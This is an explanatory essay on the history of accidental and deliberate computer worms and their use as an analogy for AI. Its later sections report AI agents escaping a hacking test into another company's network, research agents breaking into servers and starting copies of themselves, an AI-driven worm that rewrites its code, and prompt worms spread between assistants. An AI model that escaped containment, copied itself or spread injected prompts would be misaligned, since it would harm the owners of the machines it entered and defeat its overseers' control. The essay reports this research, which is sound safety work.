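Many histories call Creeper the first computer virus or worm. Bob Thomas wrote it in 1971 at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a company that helped build Arpanet. BBN was developing software called RSEXEC that let a running program move to another computer, such as one with less work to do, and Creeper demonstrated this. According to *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), Creeper would start printing a file, stop, find another computer running the Tenex operating system, and transfer itself there. It ran on one machine at a time, but Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself instead of only moving.

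In OSNews' 2014 *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson says that a program with a bug might fail to notice that it had already visited a site and go on copying itself forever. This possibility led him to write Reaper, which moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and shutting them down. Later in the interview he gives a different motive, the satisfaction of having done it.

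Creeper never got out of control. It could run only on Tenex machines whose operators had agreed to install RSEXEC, and no more than 28 Arpanet sites used Tenex. BBN ran it a few times, mostly on its own machines, and Tomlinson says it caused no unintended problems. He was recalling events from more than 40 years earlier, but Shoch and Hupp mention no trouble either in their much earlier account. Still, BBN ran Creeper too few times for this to be more than a weak test of the precautions.

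### The Xerox worm

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, many of them idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use these together as one large computer, so they wrote programs that looked for idle machines and copied themselves onto them. They called these programs worms, after the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, a program that nobody can kill.

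Each worm was made up of a set number of segments, each running on one machine. Every segment stored that number and exchanged status reports with the others. If a segment stopped reporting, the rest treated it as dead and queried one machine after another to find an idle replacement. They then sent the idle machine a request to restart and load the worm. A worm could not take over a machine that someone was using, and it contained no code for writing to a local disk.

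One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines as a test. By morning dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted one, it briefly ran the memory test that Altos ran when idle, and then the worm loaded itself and crashed the machine again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines and no longer started properly. Each new copy would then have failed at once, so the worm would have stayed below its set size and kept searching for more machines.

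If they were right, the size limit failed because it counted only running segments. That count may have stayed small while the number of crashed machines rose. The Morris worm had almost the opposite problem, because its extra copies kept running.

The building was large and some rooms were locked, so nobody could easily find the segments that were still running. But Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and built in an emergency stop. They used a separate control program to send a message over the network telling every segment to stop, whatever else it was doing, and all of them did. About 100 crashed machines remained around the building. A crashed Alto could not be restarted over the network, so someone had to go to each one.

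The researchers later found that a worm could also grow too large when every copy worked correctly. Suppose a worm has two segments and a fault splits the network between them. Each segment can no longer reach the other, so it starts a replacement on another machine. When the connection returns, two complete worms are running on four machines.

To prevent this, Shoch and Hupp had segments exchange more information and made a segment quit if it kept failing to receive reports. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that logged changes in each worm and could shrink it or shut it down if it grew past a limit. After the test period, their worms ran without trouble until someone stopped them, and one ran for more than a month. The paper appeared in March 1982, so anyone planning a worm in 1988 could have read about the problem and some remedies.

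### The Christmas Tree program

In December 1987 a student at the university in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, West Germany, wrote a program that displayed a Christmas tree and a seasonal greeting. When someone ran it, the program also read two files listing the user's contacts, sent each contact a copy, and then deleted itself. Virus Bulletin (1990), a British journal about computer viruses, reports the student's claim that he meant it only for friends within the university.

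As described, the program had nothing to keep it inside the university. It would have stayed there only if the student's friends had no addresses elsewhere, and some evidently did. The program spread through a European academic network to its American counterpart and on to VNet, IBM's worldwide internal network. Network World's *Christmas in March?* (1999) notes that the address files could also include mailing lists, so a single entry could reach many people.

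No published growth rate for the program is as precise as those for later worms, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly it could spread. If each person who ran the program had 50 addresses and one recipient in ten ran it, each run would lead to five more, and the sixth round after the first would have more than 15,000 runs. The number of copies would level off as people learned not to run the program.

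Sources disagree about when the program reached IBM. Virus Bulletin dates the first known infection, at Clausthal, to 9 December, the first on VNet, IBM's internal network, to 15 December, and the standstill there to 17 December. The last two dates are probably wrong. *Christmas Greetings Message Ties Up IBM's Electronic Mail System*, a news summary dated 12 December, relays an Associated Press report that the message had jammed IBM plants the day before. European Stars and Stripes' *Merry makers urged to celebrate sober* (1987), a newspaper page that also carried the IBM story, puts the jam on Friday 11 December too. It says IBM discussed the incident the following Thursday, 17 December, so Virus Bulletin may have mistaken the date of the announcement for that of the jam. If the jam was on 11 December, the program took about two days to spread from one German university and jam IBM's plants.

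The jam lasted up to 90 minutes at plants across the United States, and IBM temporarily turned off links between terminals. Steve White, an IBM researcher, recalled in Time that a warning over the public address system came too late to stop the mail system from crashing. The company said there was no permanent damage, although some employees lost unsaved work when they switched off their computers to get rid of the message.

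Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003), of IBM's research center, call the program a worm. By Spafford's definition it was not quite one, because somebody had to run each copy. But if the student was telling the truth, it got out of control by accident almost a year before Morris's worm did, and on a much larger network than the one at Xerox.

### A worm that kept to one copy

Seven weeks after the Morris worm, another worm spread through the DECnet networks of NASA and the Energy Department. It sent users a greeting from "Father Christmas" with advice to stop computing and have a good time at home. Virus Bulletin describes it as a harmless prank that ran only one copy on each host. Morris called his own worm a "dismal failure" at his trial and told the jury that he had also wanted one copy per host.

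Virus Bulletin mentions no overloaded hosts in the Father Christmas case. This is some evidence that extra copies caused most of the Morris worm's damage, but the two worms differed in other ways. For example, the Father Christmas worm did not spend hours guessing passwords.

The WANK worm, which spread on the same networks in October 1989, also checked for an earlier copy by looking for a process with a particular kind of name, and quit if it found one. Virus Bulletin printed instructions for running a dummy process with such a name, which would make the worm treat a clean machine as infected. Morris had feared this kind of defense when he let some copies of his worm skip their check.

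### Welchia

The Welchia worm appeared in August 2003, a week after another worm, Blaster, began infecting Windows computers. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted any copy of Blaster it found, and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw. Its author apparently meant it to help, but nobody has identified the author, so the only evidence is what the worm did.

Welchia removed many copies of Blaster, but it searched for new targets by sending huge numbers of short test messages, which jammed some of the networks it was meant to protect. It also sometimes failed to install the repair. Its author had set it to delete itself in 2004, which limited how long it would run but did little to reduce traffic before then.

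Reaper had the same basic purpose as Welchia, but its task was much easier because Tomlinson knew how many machines it had to visit, and their operators had agreed to run the software it used. Welchia's author had no list of machines and no one's permission.

### Samy

In October 2005 Samy Kamkar, then 19, put code in his profile on the social network MySpace. When other members viewed the profile, their browsers ran the code, which added Kamkar as a friend and copied itself into their own profiles. Anyone who then viewed those profiles got it too.

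Kamkar later wrote that he had expected to become popular among his friends. After about eight hours the code had reached some 200 people, and he calculated that he would gain 600 friends a day if it kept spreading at the same rate. But every new profile was also spreading the code, and within about 20 hours of its release it had reached more than a million profiles. The total had doubled about 12 times since it stood at 200, or roughly once an hour.

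Kamkar had no way to recall the code. MySpace ended the outbreak by taking the site offline and removing the code from its members' profiles. It could do so because it controlled every computer that stored a copy, whereas nobody had that kind of control over the Internet in 1988.

### How fast a worm can grow

Two later worms show how little time people may have to respond. Researchers at CAIDA, a group that studies Internet traffic, found that Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. Early on, the number doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer spread faster in January 2003, with infections doubling about every 8.5 seconds at first. It infected at least 75,000 computers and reached most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

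Slammer spread so fast because the whole worm fitted into one small message, and an infected computer could keep sending copies without waiting for replies. At its early rate, one copy would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Reaching that number took longer in practice, partly because the worm clogged the connections it used.

Sudduth sent his warning about the Morris worm several hours after the release. A warning that late might still have helped many sites against Code Red, but Slammer would already have reached nearly every computer it could infect. Even the emergency stop at Xerox depended on people noticing the trouble, which they did only the next morning.

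### The failures that recur

The table compares the cases in which a program went beyond its author's apparent intentions.

| Program | Intended limit | What broke the limit | Growth | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox worm, around 1980 | A few machines | Probably a corrupted copy that crashed each new machine | About 100 machines overnight | A built-in stop message |
| Christmas Tree, 1987 | Friends at one university | Address files that included outsiders | From one university to IBM in about two days | IBM cut links between terminals |
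| Morris worm, 1988 | One copy per host and little load | A faulty check and very frequent infections | Thousands of hosts overnight | Repairs and disconnection by sites |
| Welchia, 2003 | Helping infected computers, until 2004 | Heavy traffic from its search for targets | Worldwide within days | Repairs, filtering and its end date |
| Samy, 2005 | Popularity among friends | Every infected profile spread the code | More than a million profiles in about 20 hours | MySpace went offline and removed it |

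Most of these programs could not enforce the limits their authors intended. The student who wrote Christmas Tree wanted to reach his friends, but his program could not identify them. Kamkar's code had no maximum number of profiles it could spread to. Morris and the Xerox researchers did write limits into their programs, but both limits failed under conditions they had not planned for.

Only the Xerox researchers could stop every copy themselves. Their case also involved the fewest machines, but that may have been because their network had few machines left to crash. Unlike the others, they ran their experiment on their employer's network, where the stop message could reach every segment. On the Internet of 1988, congestion or a disconnected site could have kept such a message from reaching some copies. Anyone fighting the worm could also have used a stop message, which may be why authors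 who want a worm to survive leave it out.

None of these authors appears to have measured the growth rate on a small scale before release. The Xerox worm was a test, but the researchers left it unattended. Kamkar had figures from the first eight hours but misread them, so measurement helps only if the author allows for exponential growth.

### Accidents and attacks

Most well-known worms of the early 2000s were attacks. Badtrans recorded what people typed and sent out their passwords, Bagle let intruders into infected computers, and Blaster carried code to flood a Microsoft website with traffic. Accidents seem to be a minority among large worms, but no one can give a firm proportion because so many authors remain unknown. The two categories also overlap, because someone who releases a worm to do harm can still misjudge how far it will spread.

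The evidence about intent is uneven too. Morris, Kamkar and the German student all said they had not meant to cause so much trouble. Anyone who has been caught has a reason to say this, and people who were never caught have usually said nothing. Shoch and Hupp are more reliable witnesses because they described their mistake in a technical paper and faced no charges.

The cases in the table are also little evidence of how often self-copying programs get out of control, because the table lists only programs that did. A program that stopped after three machines would rarely have made the news. Even the Xerox crash might have stayed unknown outside the company if the researchers had not published it. Estimating how common such accidents are would require a count of all the self-copying programs people have released, including those that stayed within their limits, and nobody has kept that record.

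## How the worm became a comparison for AI

People worried about self-copying AI well before 2024, but clear references to the Morris worm are hard to find in their writing from that time. The comparison became common only in 2026, after researchers built a worm that ran on a language model and after AI agents broke into a company's network.

### Before 2024

The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018), an example of the earlier writing, describes a scenario in which people build general-purpose programs to optimize and clean up computer systems. For sensible reasons, they then give the programs more freedom and the ability to hide from antivirus software, copy themselves, and move around in search of data. Eventually the programs evolve out of control, without anyone having broken into anything.

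The article likens the copying to that of "Trojan viruses", although the Morris worm had hidden itself, copied itself and moved between machines 30 years earlier. The comparison is loose because a Trojan is a harmful program disguised as a useful one, and most Trojans do not copy themselves. Writers may have had little reason to mention the 1988 worm because no AI system at the time of the article could break into a computer and start a copy of itself there.

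### From a name to an argument

In 2024 the researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi gave the name "Morris II" to a prompt worm, which is text that makes an AI assistant pass the same text, but not the model itself, on to other assistants. According to the business magazine Raconteur, the name honors the 1988 worm, and the work came from the software company Intuit, the Technion in Israel and Cornell Tech, which is part of Morris's old university. The researchers tested Morris II on email assistants in a closed setting, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that they showed only that such a worm was feasible.

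The name was more a tribute than an argument. By 2025, though, people discussing AI safety online were citing the worm as evidence of what self-copying AI models might do. In February 2026, Ars Technica mentioned the worm in an article about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The worry was again that prompts would spread from one agent to another.

In June the comparison moved to a worm that uses a language model to choose and adapt its attacks on each new host. Researchers at the University of Toronto had built one and run it on a simulated company network. In *A new AI-powered computer worm*, Goldman (2026) reported that Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit that studies AI security, thought the Toronto worm should be a wake-up call to the industry, as the Morris worm had been.

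Most of the other comparisons followed an incident in July. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its AI agents' hacking ability, and the agents got out of the test and into the network of Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for developers. On 3 August the security writer Bruce Schneier asked how this differed from the Morris worm. Two days later Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), called the incident the most consequential hack since the worm. Will Knight of Wired also mentioned the worm that month, as did an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

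By August, people were applying the comparison to an event that did not need to involve a worm. Schneier asked about an experiment that got loose, and Joyce discussed how much the breach would change people's thinking. Neither was making a point about self-copying. These writers use the worm to support four different claims, and some make more than one.

### A harmless purpose can end in large damage

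The blog Unmitigated Risk, whose writer was 13 in 1988 and followed the news of the worm closely, draws the lesson that "even well-intentioned actions can spiral into unforeseen consequences". It applies this to AI agents, which do not follow a fixed script and often reach a goal in ways nobody expected. Morris misjudged a program although he had written every step of it, and people who start an AI agent have even less basis for predicting what it will do because they have not written the steps.

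There is good evidence that Morris did not mean to overload anyone's computer, and the argument depends only on that. Calling him "well-intentioned" is generous, because he collected other people's passwords and hid where the worm came from.

In the Wired newsletter *AI Hacks Are Bad. AI Worms and Viruses Will Be Worse*, Knight writes that Morris set out to measure the Internet and inadvertently created a self-replicating program. The Foundation for American Innovation also says in its essay that he was measuring the network. Morris gave a different purpose at his trial, but the argument does not depend on which is true, because neither purpose required any damage.

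The word "inadvertently" is a more serious mistake. Morris meant the program to copy itself, and only the number of copies was unintended. Knight asks whether AI models might start replicating when nobody wants them to, and the worm cannot show that this might happen because its copying was deliberate. Knight's main evidence for that possibility comes from laboratory tests.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which Morris was convicted. He wrote that Morris's worm "was also an experiment that escaped the lab".

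Morris released the worm onto other people's computers on purpose, while OpenAI meant its test to stay isolated, and Schneier's legal point depends on this difference. The appeals court upheld Morris's conviction because he had intended to enter those computers without permission, even if he had not intended the damage. A reader who commented on Schneier's post thought recklessness described OpenAI's conduct better than intent. But the offense of reckless damage in the current Act still requires intentional access, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody intended the break-in.

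### Copying across many machines outruns the defenders

The worm could enter thousands of computers in 1988 because they shared flaws in the same Berkeley software. McGraw thinks an AI-driven worm would not need its targets to share a flaw. An ordinary worm checks each machine for a flaw its author already knew about, but a worm with a language model, he told Goldman, can "just try to hack it with any bug that it can find", so repairing one flaw would not stop the worm. He also thinks small models with published weights, which anyone can download and run, are now good enough to direct such a worm.

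Joyce's version of the claim is about speed. *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, 2026) summarizes his argument that AI agents can look for security gaps around the clock, while defenders still depend on people to review alerts and approve updates. Companies usually test an update before installing it widely, and Joyce fears that attackers could exploit a newly announced flaw before the tests are finished. For devices connected directly to the Internet, he would install the manufacturer's updates immediately and accept the risk that a bad one causes an outage. Berkeley's programmers took a similar risk in 1988 with their hurried first repair for sendmail, which opened a new security hole.

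McGraw contrasts AI worms with older ones too sharply. By Goldman's account, he said that traditional worms each relied on one particular bug, and gave Heartbleed and WannaCry as examples. But Heartbleed was a flaw in encryption software, not a worm, and the Morris worm had four ways into a computer. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), by the Toronto researchers, draws a more careful distinction that supports McGraw's argument just as well. According to the paper, some worms carry several attacks, but their author chooses them all in advance, whereas an AI-driven worm could work out new ones as it spreads.

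Some people writing online about AI safety have gone further, mistakenly claiming that unplugging machines did little to stop the worm and using this as evidence that nobody could simply switch off a dangerous AI. Sites that disconnected from the network kept the worm out, restarting a machine removed every copy on it, and most sites were clear within two days. The difficulty was getting hundreds of separate sites to act at about the same time, when some had disconnected and could not receive the instructions.

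### The event is a timely warning

At the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, Joyce said he had to go back to the Morris worm to find something "equivalent to how it's going to change the way we think our infrastructure", according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026). He was predicting how people will react, and he could be right even if the two events worked differently and did different amounts of damage.

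His reason was that he had been wrong about language models. He had expected them to help hackers write convincing emails and make fake images, but not to be much use in the technical stages of an attack. The breach showed him that they can now analyze programs and networks well enough to find and exploit flaws. He had run cybersecurity at the NSA, so if he needed this demonstration, other people responsible for networks may have needed it too.

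The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) has the fullest argument for treating such an event as a warning. Its author, who is writing a history of hacking, calls the Morris worm "cheap". The worm was an accident that came from inside the United States, and people could study its code and find out what its creator had intended. OpenAI's agents likewise left messages that investigators can read, whereas a hostile attacker would not disclose its methods. The paper concludes that people should treat accidents of this kind as "a gift" and even welcome them.

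The essay takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that complex systems will have accidents however well people manage them. He thought society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies as a result. The essay instead concludes that an accident can cost less than rebuilding the technology, and that people learn from accidents.

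Schneier also wrote that the same attack would have been an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. He was criticizing how leniently OpenAI was being treated, but his remark also supports the essay's point that a domestic accident is easier to learn from.

The idea that the worm did some good dates back to 1988. The essay describes slides that Clifford Stoll showed at the government meeting on 8 November that year, in which he called the worm a "consciousness raising" event for security. Cornell's commission thought Morris deserved no credit for this. The two views are compatible, because an accident can be a useful warning without excusing the person who caused it.

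The essay overstates how well anyone understood Morris's motives, but its argument depends only on the facts that no hostile government was behind the worm and that the worm destroyed no files.

### The event shows which institutions to build

McGraw and Joyce mostly want organizations to fix their software or update it faster. The Foundation for American Innovation essay focuses more on who will respond when that fails. According to the essay, the network in 1988 depended on a few people who "happened to know each other's phone numbers". CERT was supposed to make such personal connections less necessary.

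The author, drawing on Slayton and Clarke, argues that trust was the hard part of building a network of such teams, because the friendships people had relied on to stop the worm could not grow as fast as the Internet. Experts spent about 15 years writing standards and a handbook for new teams. When the Melissa virus spread by email in 1999, much of the world still had no team. Teams in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region later developed their own drills and ways of vetting members from regional friendships rather than a worldwide standard.

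The author wants people to build similar groups for AI agents now, before somebody sends out agents to do harm. AI companies currently disclose incidents voluntarily, so the public has to rely on their good faith. The essay describes Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic lets other companies use its Mythos model to find weaknesses in important software, as a small step forward. The author also warns against banning whole categories of experiment, which could hold back progress without making anyone safer. This position differs from that of Schneier, who used the same history to call for a prosecution.

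The essay mistakenly describes the people who fought the worm as "for the most part, strangers to one another", although its next paragraph credits their personal connections with saving the network. Spafford's account supports the claim about connections. If strangers had organized the defense in two days, that would undermine this argument, because it would suggest that people can manage such an emergency without a permanent institution.

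### Smaller mistakes about 1988

The mistakes in this table do not affect the arguments. Some come from reports about AI worms that mention 1988 only in passing, such as Rigby's *Zero-Click Malware*, a short notice about Morris II.

| Retelling | Where it appears | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| The Morris worm was the first worm | Knight; Rigby | Xerox researchers ran worms around 1980 |
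| Computer viruses came after it | Knight | In 1988 people were already arguing over whether to call it a virus |
| Morris created it at MIT | Goldman, reporting McGraw | He was at Cornell and released it through a computer at MIT |
| It infected 6,000 machines, or 10 percent of the Internet | Foundation for American Innovation | The 10 percent was a guess, and 2,000 to 3,000 machines has more support |
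| Thousands of computers stopped at about 11:28 p.m. on 2 November | Foundation for American Innovation | By midnight only a few more than a dozen sites had recorded attacks or infections |

The time of 11:28 p.m. is probably a time zone mix-up. The essay says that a scientist at Berkeley sent a warning at 2:28 a.m., exactly three hours later, which is the difference between Eastern and Pacific time. Both times probably refer to the same message, "We are under attack", which Peter Yee sent from California.

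## Laboratory tests of AI systems that copy themselves

Knight's warning about self-replicating models and McGraw's about AI worms both draw on laboratory experiments, which tested AI self-replication, AI-driven worms and prompt worms. In AI self-replication, an AI agent places its model on another machine and starts a working copy there. This requires moving the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, which can exceed 100 gigabytes. The copies of an AI-driven worm can instead share one model, and a prompt worm spreads only text.

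In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the agent to copy itself or built it to do so. The results are therefore much better evidence of how well agents can copy themselves than of whether they would do it unasked.

### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

The best-known early tests came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two models whose weights anyone can download, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. They connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself, and did not intervene. The Llama agent produced a working copy in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine. Neither refused in any trial. In three trials the Llama agent did not work out how to copy itself, for example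 because it never started a model for the copy to run on. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model while trying to fix a suspected conflict.

In these trials, the copy ran on the same isolated computer as the original. The researchers say they had earlier seen an agent copy itself between two connected computers, but they give no success rate.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 32 models. This time the agent had to set up its copy in a separate container, a walled-off environment that behaves much like another computer. The researchers gave the agent the credentials to open the container, so it did not have to break in. They made the task harder by leaving some necessary software off the installation list. A trial counted as a success if the copied model and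 the program around it were both running and responded to a test message.

Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion each succeeded seven times. A Qwen model with 14 billion, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Models with higher scores on a general test tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.69. With only ten trials per model, though, a difference of one or two successes means little.

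The researchers mainly chose models with published weights. An agent that uses a company's model over the Internet does not have the weights, so a copy of the agent would still depend on the company's servers, and the company could shut off both the agent and the copy.

OpenAI and Google had reported that their models could complete only a few of the steps of self-replication. Pan and colleagues found this hard to accept, because the models they tested ranked below the companies' models on public leaderboards. They suspect that the companies' tests did not show everything the models could do, perhaps because of the programs that connected the models to tools. But the Fudan task may also have been easier, since the agent received its credentials at the start.

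The UK government's AI Security Institute has separately tested the skills an AI system needs to copy itself. Its RepliBench tests (2025) cover obtaining computing resources, extracting a model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Good results on separate steps can overstate an agent's ability to complete the whole process. An agent that completes each of four steps 80 percent of the time would complete all four only about 41 percent of the time.

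The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reports that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The tasks are simplified, and the institute withholds details of its riskier tests to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the tests match real conditions. If the tasks stayed the same between 2023 and 2025, the increase is more informative than the 60 percent figure.

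### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research made their agents break into the target machine, which the Fudan agents could use from the start. They built four web applications, each with one easy flaw of a common type, and ran them on servers with the graphics processors (GPUs) that large models need. Each application also held login details for its server. The researchers told the agent to break into a specific server and set up a working copy, but the agent had to find the flaw itself.

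The table gives results for the first target. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install the largest Qwen model instead. These agents could break in and set up a large model, but they did not copy themselves.

| Agent's model | Model it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, all runs | Success, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
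| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 27% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 72.5% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
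| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 15% | 33% |

The researchers' headline figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This is reasonable for measuring ability, because a refusal does not show whether the agent would have succeeded, but it makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of the runs it did not refuse, but in only 15 percent of all its runs. Refusals are weak protection, because they depended on how the researchers worded the task and anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

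The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 percent with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Most of this improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 got full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but usually failed to transfer the Qwen model or get it running. The test cannot show how much the models improved at hacking, because the older ones already broke in almost every time.

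Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a different security flaw on each of the last three. They gave one instruction to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine. The agent broke into the second machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third reached the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened until the researchers ended the test. But the researchers had set up each machine in advance with the address of the next.

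This shows that the process can repeat, but not that copies would multiply, because each copy in the chain made only one more. Whether copies multiply also depends on how long each one lasts, as it did with the Morris worm. Suppose that an attempt takes an hour and works 6 percent of the time, which was the rate for Qwen3.5-122B at the third step of a separate chain test. A copy would then make a new one about every 17 hours, so copies would multiply only if they lasted longer than that on average and never ran short of suitable targets. At a 33 percent success rate, they would need to last only about three hours.

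### A worm that works out its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the Toronto researchers tested how a worm spreads through an entire simulated company network of 33 virtual machines running various versions of Linux and Windows. They planted at least one flaw in every machine, mostly of kinds common in real companies, and installed no security software. They started one copy of the worm, let it run for seven days without intervening, and repeated the experiment 15 times. The worm used a downloadable model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

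On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70 percent, and started copies on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent. The researchers instead say that it broke into 73.8 percent, which matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of flaws the worm correctly identified. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations.

About 44 percent of individual break-in attempts worked. In two-thirds of the failures, the worm had chosen a suitable method but written faulty attack code. The worm still reached most of the network because different copies kept trying the difficult machines. On a real network, the failed attempts would have given defenders more chances to notice it.

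The worm relied heavily on software that the researchers wrote around the model. Early in development, the model often made mistakes when it tried to install the worm on a new machine, so the researchers built tools to do most of that work. With these tools, the worm started a copy on 88 percent of the machines it had taken over. The model still had to deal with problems that varied between machines, such as missing software.

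The researchers had only 30 GPUs, so in the main runs, which were simulated in parallel, all copies of the worm used a shared pool of models that was already running instead of copying the model. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a machine with a GPU in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers argue that sharing the pool did not inflate the number of machines infected, but they accept that a worm starting with one GPU might spread more slowly. No run tested the worm setting up new models while it spread through the network for a week.

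The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. They gave the worm published information about the flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is good evidence that such a worm could use a new flaw soon after its announcement. The result does not show that the worm could discover unknown flaws, because the published information for at least two of these machines included instructions for exploiting them.

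The Toronto worm also avoided reinfection better than the Morris worm did. A copy reserved a target before attacking it, so that two copies would not attack the same machine, and it skipped machines that already had a copy. A new copy of the Morris worm checked for an existing one only after it was running on the host. The Toronto worm also spread much more slowly. The number of infected machines rose roughly linearly, then leveled off as the worm ran out of easy targets. A network of 33 machines leaves little room for exponential growth, so growth on a larger network might not be linear.

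The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after an attack or a copying attempt failed. The researchers had expected that they couldn't rely on any safeguard inside the infected machines, so they used controls outside the virtual machines to keep the worm off the Internet.

### Text that passes between assistants

Prompt worms exploit language models' difficulty in telling information from instructions. The best-known example, Morris II, targeted email assistants that look up stored messages when they write replies. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) notes that Morris II spread without any action by users, unlike the Christmas Tree program of 1987.

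Lee and Tiwari described a similar process, which they call prompt infection, among agents that work together and exchange messages. In both studies, people designed the text to copy itself, and the assistants were not trying to spread anything. A company could stop a prompt worm among its own assistants by changing what they are allowed to read or send, but this would not stop copies of a model running on other people's machines.

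A prompt worm needs very little computing power to spread, because the assistants' owners have already paid for the models. Its growth depends on how many other assistants each infected assistant reaches. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN shows that measuring this number separately for each type of assistant can be misleading.

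Suppose a company has email assistants and coding assistants, and each infected assistant infects an average of 0.5 others of its own type. The worm would die out within either type alone. But if each also infects an average of 0.6 assistants of the other type, it infects 1.1 in total, and the worm spreads. In Matsuoka's own example, the combined figure is 1.092, which would multiply the number of new infections by about 2.4 over ten rounds. Limiting what the assistants can send out and what they store reduces the figure to 0.381. These numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the mechanism works, and nobody has measured the equivalent for assistants in ordinary use.

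### What a defended network would change

Nobody tried to stop the agents in the Fudan, Palisade or Toronto tests. Real companies often have software that blocks suspicious requests, limits repeated attempts or watches for intruders. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no such software and that real web applications rarely expose a server's login details so easily. After breaking into a real application, an agent would usually need further steps to take over the server it runs on.

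The Toronto researchers used a network where every machine was vulnerable, which they defend as a way of testing whether the worm could find and exploit realistic flaws. The design suited that purpose, because if half the machines had been secure, a poor result might have meant only that the worm had few targets. But because every machine was vulnerable, the 62 percent figure does not estimate how much of a real company's network such a worm would reach.

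Some of the researchers' choices instead limited what their systems could do. The Toronto group left out features that would have helped the worm hide or survive removal. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or adjust their software to a particular model. An attacker who added such features, training or adjustments might get better results on the same targets. No experiment has tested these improvements together with the defenses that the targets lacked, so it is not known which would have the larger effect.

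Self-replicating agents also need suitable machines. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would probably be finding servers that have enough GPU memory, are reachable from the Internet and can be broken into. They avoided this problem in their experiments by telling the agent where to go. The Toronto worm had to search for its targets, but all of them were on one small network, and machines without GPUs could use a model running elsewhere.

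A large transfer could also reveal an agent. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests is about 119 gigabytes, and sending it would take up all of a one-gigabit-per-second connection for about 16 minutes. The new copy would then keep one or more GPUs busy, which their owner might notice.

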